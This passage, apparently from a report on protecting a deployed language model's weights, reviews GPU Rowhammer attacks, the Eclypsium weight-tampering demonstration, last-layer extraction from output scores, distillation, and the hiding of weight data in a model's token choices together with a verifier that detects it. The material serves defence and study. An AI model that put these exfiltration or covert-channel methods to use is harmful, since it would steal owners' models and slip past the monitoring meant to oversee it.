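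Hardware can't distinguish the attacker's instructions from the program's, so the owner has to limit what a successful attacker can do. The owner can remove unused features, such as array prompts, and run the code that parses requests in a separate process without access to the GPUs. The virtual machine can also block all network connections except the one that carries prompts and answers. After a fix, the owner has to delete the old program's measurement from the key service's list.

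CloakLM protects weights in GPU memory but doesn't solve this problem. Jain and colleagues, who built it, assume that the serving computer is trustworthy, including its operating system, drivers and serving software. They consider attackers who obtain raw bytes from outside, using a neighbouring computer that reads GPU memory, another GPU on the same fast network, or a device that taps the PCIe link.

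Such an attacker normally benefits from the tidy way in which serving programs store a model, with the layers in order and each in one continuous stretch of memory. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

- It fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages of each layer across GPU memory and can rearrange them periodically.

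The GPU translates the serving program's addresses, so the program still reads the model in order. Code that gets into the program through a bug can do the same, so scattering the model in memory doesn't hinder it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S cards with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. Their method tries different orders of the pieces until the model gives a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which have

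32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

possible orders. A cleverer attacker might look for pages whose contents fit together instead of trying every order. The tests don't rule that out, and Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence. They aim to make theft expensive, not impossible.

They also emulated a PCIe tap because they didn't have the hardware for a real one. The stolen copy was a simple two-way classifier, and loading the layers in random order cut its accuracy from about 90 to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

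| Part of CloakLM | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per GB |
| Random loading order | Negligible |
| Scattering the pages | About 1.5 seconds per GPU each time |
| Answering prompts | No measurable slowdown if rearrangement is rare |

At that rate, the PCIe traffic would add more than seven minutes to loading 400 GB through one link, though less if eight GPUs load in parallel. In return, copying 48 GB out of a GPU takes over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, which wouldn't stop an attacker who can wait that long.

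CloakLM is most useful on accelerators without a confidential mode. On the example server, encryption already protects the PCIe link and a firewall protects GPU memory. Scattering the pages could still hinder an attacker who got past the firewall, but the owner would first have to test whether CloakLM works in confidential mode.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker may want to damage the model instead of stealing it. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from the rows beside it and change their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can thus alter data it has no permission to write.

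Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in GPU memory with a Rowhammer attack. They ran an ordinary program beside another user's neural networks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The flipped bits lowered the networks' accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

A few flips can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has 5 bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶:

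0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655.

The oversized weight then swamps the others in its part of the calculation.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which control which memory each program may use. This gave their program access to all of the GPU's memory, where it read a language model's weights and an encryption library's secret keys. It also changed one branch in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were intact, so a fresh hash of them would still have matched. The researchers went on to take over the host computer.

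NVIDIA had advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that this isn't enough. By hammering the important rows harder, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. All four cards in the table below were vulnerable.

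| Card | Flips per GB, error correction off | Pairs of flips in one protected 16-byte group, in four memory banks |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 |

With error correction on, the A6000 had 94 errors that it detected but couldn't repair, about one per hour. Each one crashed the GPU, so an attacker could keep a shared machine offline for more than five hours a day. Another error flipped three bits, which the card treated as a single flip and corrected wrongly without warning. Even the detected errors helped the attacker, because programs could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU shut them down. After four days of preparation, the team could take over the host in under two minutes.

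The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA points out that the same patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory the researchers tested. A B200 uses newer HBM with some error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues warn that this correction can also fail when several bits flip together, but they haven't shown such an attack on it.

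The example server is also less exposed because every attack in this series requires attackers to run their own program on the GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, which none of the four vulnerable cards has, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine, so another tenant can't run a program on it. Someone who got in through a serving bug could run one, but would already have easier ways to change the weights.

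The loader's hash check doesn't detect this damage, because the bits flip after the weights have reached the GPU, perhaps weeks later. To find flipped weights, the serving program has to periodically rehash the copy in GPU memory. A Blackwell GPU can read its 50 GB of weights in under a hundredth of a second, so computing the hashes would take most of the time. The owner should also send test prompts with known answers, which might reveal damage to the program code that a hash of the weights would miss.

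### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

A host with access to the model's memory can change the weights directly, without Rowhammer. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this that it had prepared with NVIDIA.

The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that researchers remotely altered a model's weights and thereby raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

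Attackers could tamper with a model through the infrastructure beneath it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the layers that control a running model, including software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The host computer is the easiest target. Eclypsium warns that a small change could make a coding model choose unsafe software components or weaken certificate checks. NVIDIA has separately warned about baseboard management controllers, which can give an intruder lasting access and whose activity normal security monitoring often misses.

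Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these results, as its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) appears on a website that also sells protection for AI infrastructure. NVIDIA also announced its own new security platform. However, two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and the basic claim is unsurprising: an administrator can write to GPU memory on an ordinary server.

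Eclypsium's demonstration is strong evidence for turning confidential mode on, but it did not test whether the mode stops the attack. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block these routes. IBM's scan of an H100's control registers is consistent with that, although the scan tested only reads. An owner could ask Eclypsium to repeat the demonstration against a server in confidential mode.

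### Copying a model through its answers

Even a perfect TEE has to let answers out, and answers contain information about the weights. Part of a model can leak through simple algebra. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list x of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wx.

v may be 100,000 or more, while h is usually a few thousand, so all the score lists lie in a space with only h dimensions, whatever the prompts were. Someone who collects more than h complete lists can work out h and recover W up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

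In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues report doing this to two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The attack required an interface that revealed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted theirs in response. The method recovers only the last layer. If the example model had a vocabulary of 128,000 and h were 12,288, that layer would hold about 1.6 billion of its 200 billion weights, or 0.8 per cent. The owner can prevent the attack by having the measured serving program return only text.

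Returning only text doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. The new model may do much of the same work, although distillation doesn't recover the original weights. Distillation requires many answers, a base model and computing power for training. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

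RAND's cap on outgoing data would slow such a campaign but not rule out a smaller one. If an answer averages 2,000 bytes, 16 million answers come to 32 GB. The example server's 5 GB a year would still allow

5 × 10⁹ ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 million answers,

which may be plenty for copying one narrow skill, such as writing radiology reports.

RAND designed the cap mainly for a different leak, in which a compromised server hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the server can encode data in its choice. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking the answers on a separate, trusted machine, which runs the same model on the same prompts and looks for tokens the model would have been very unlikely to choose. On a 30-billion-parameter model,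 this cut the amount of data an attacker could hide by more than 99.5 per cent, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. The check can't detect distillation, because distillation uses the model's genuine answers.

Companies usually look for distillation by examining what each customer asks. That conflicts with the promise that nobody, including the model owner, can read users' prompts. The serving program could instead count each account's questions inside the TEE and report only that an account had exceeded a limit, so the owner could block it without seeing any prompts. Users could confirm this from the program's source code and its measurement. A hospital with a few dozen staff would rarely reach the limit, but someone copying the model might stay below it by spreading the questions over thousands of accounts.
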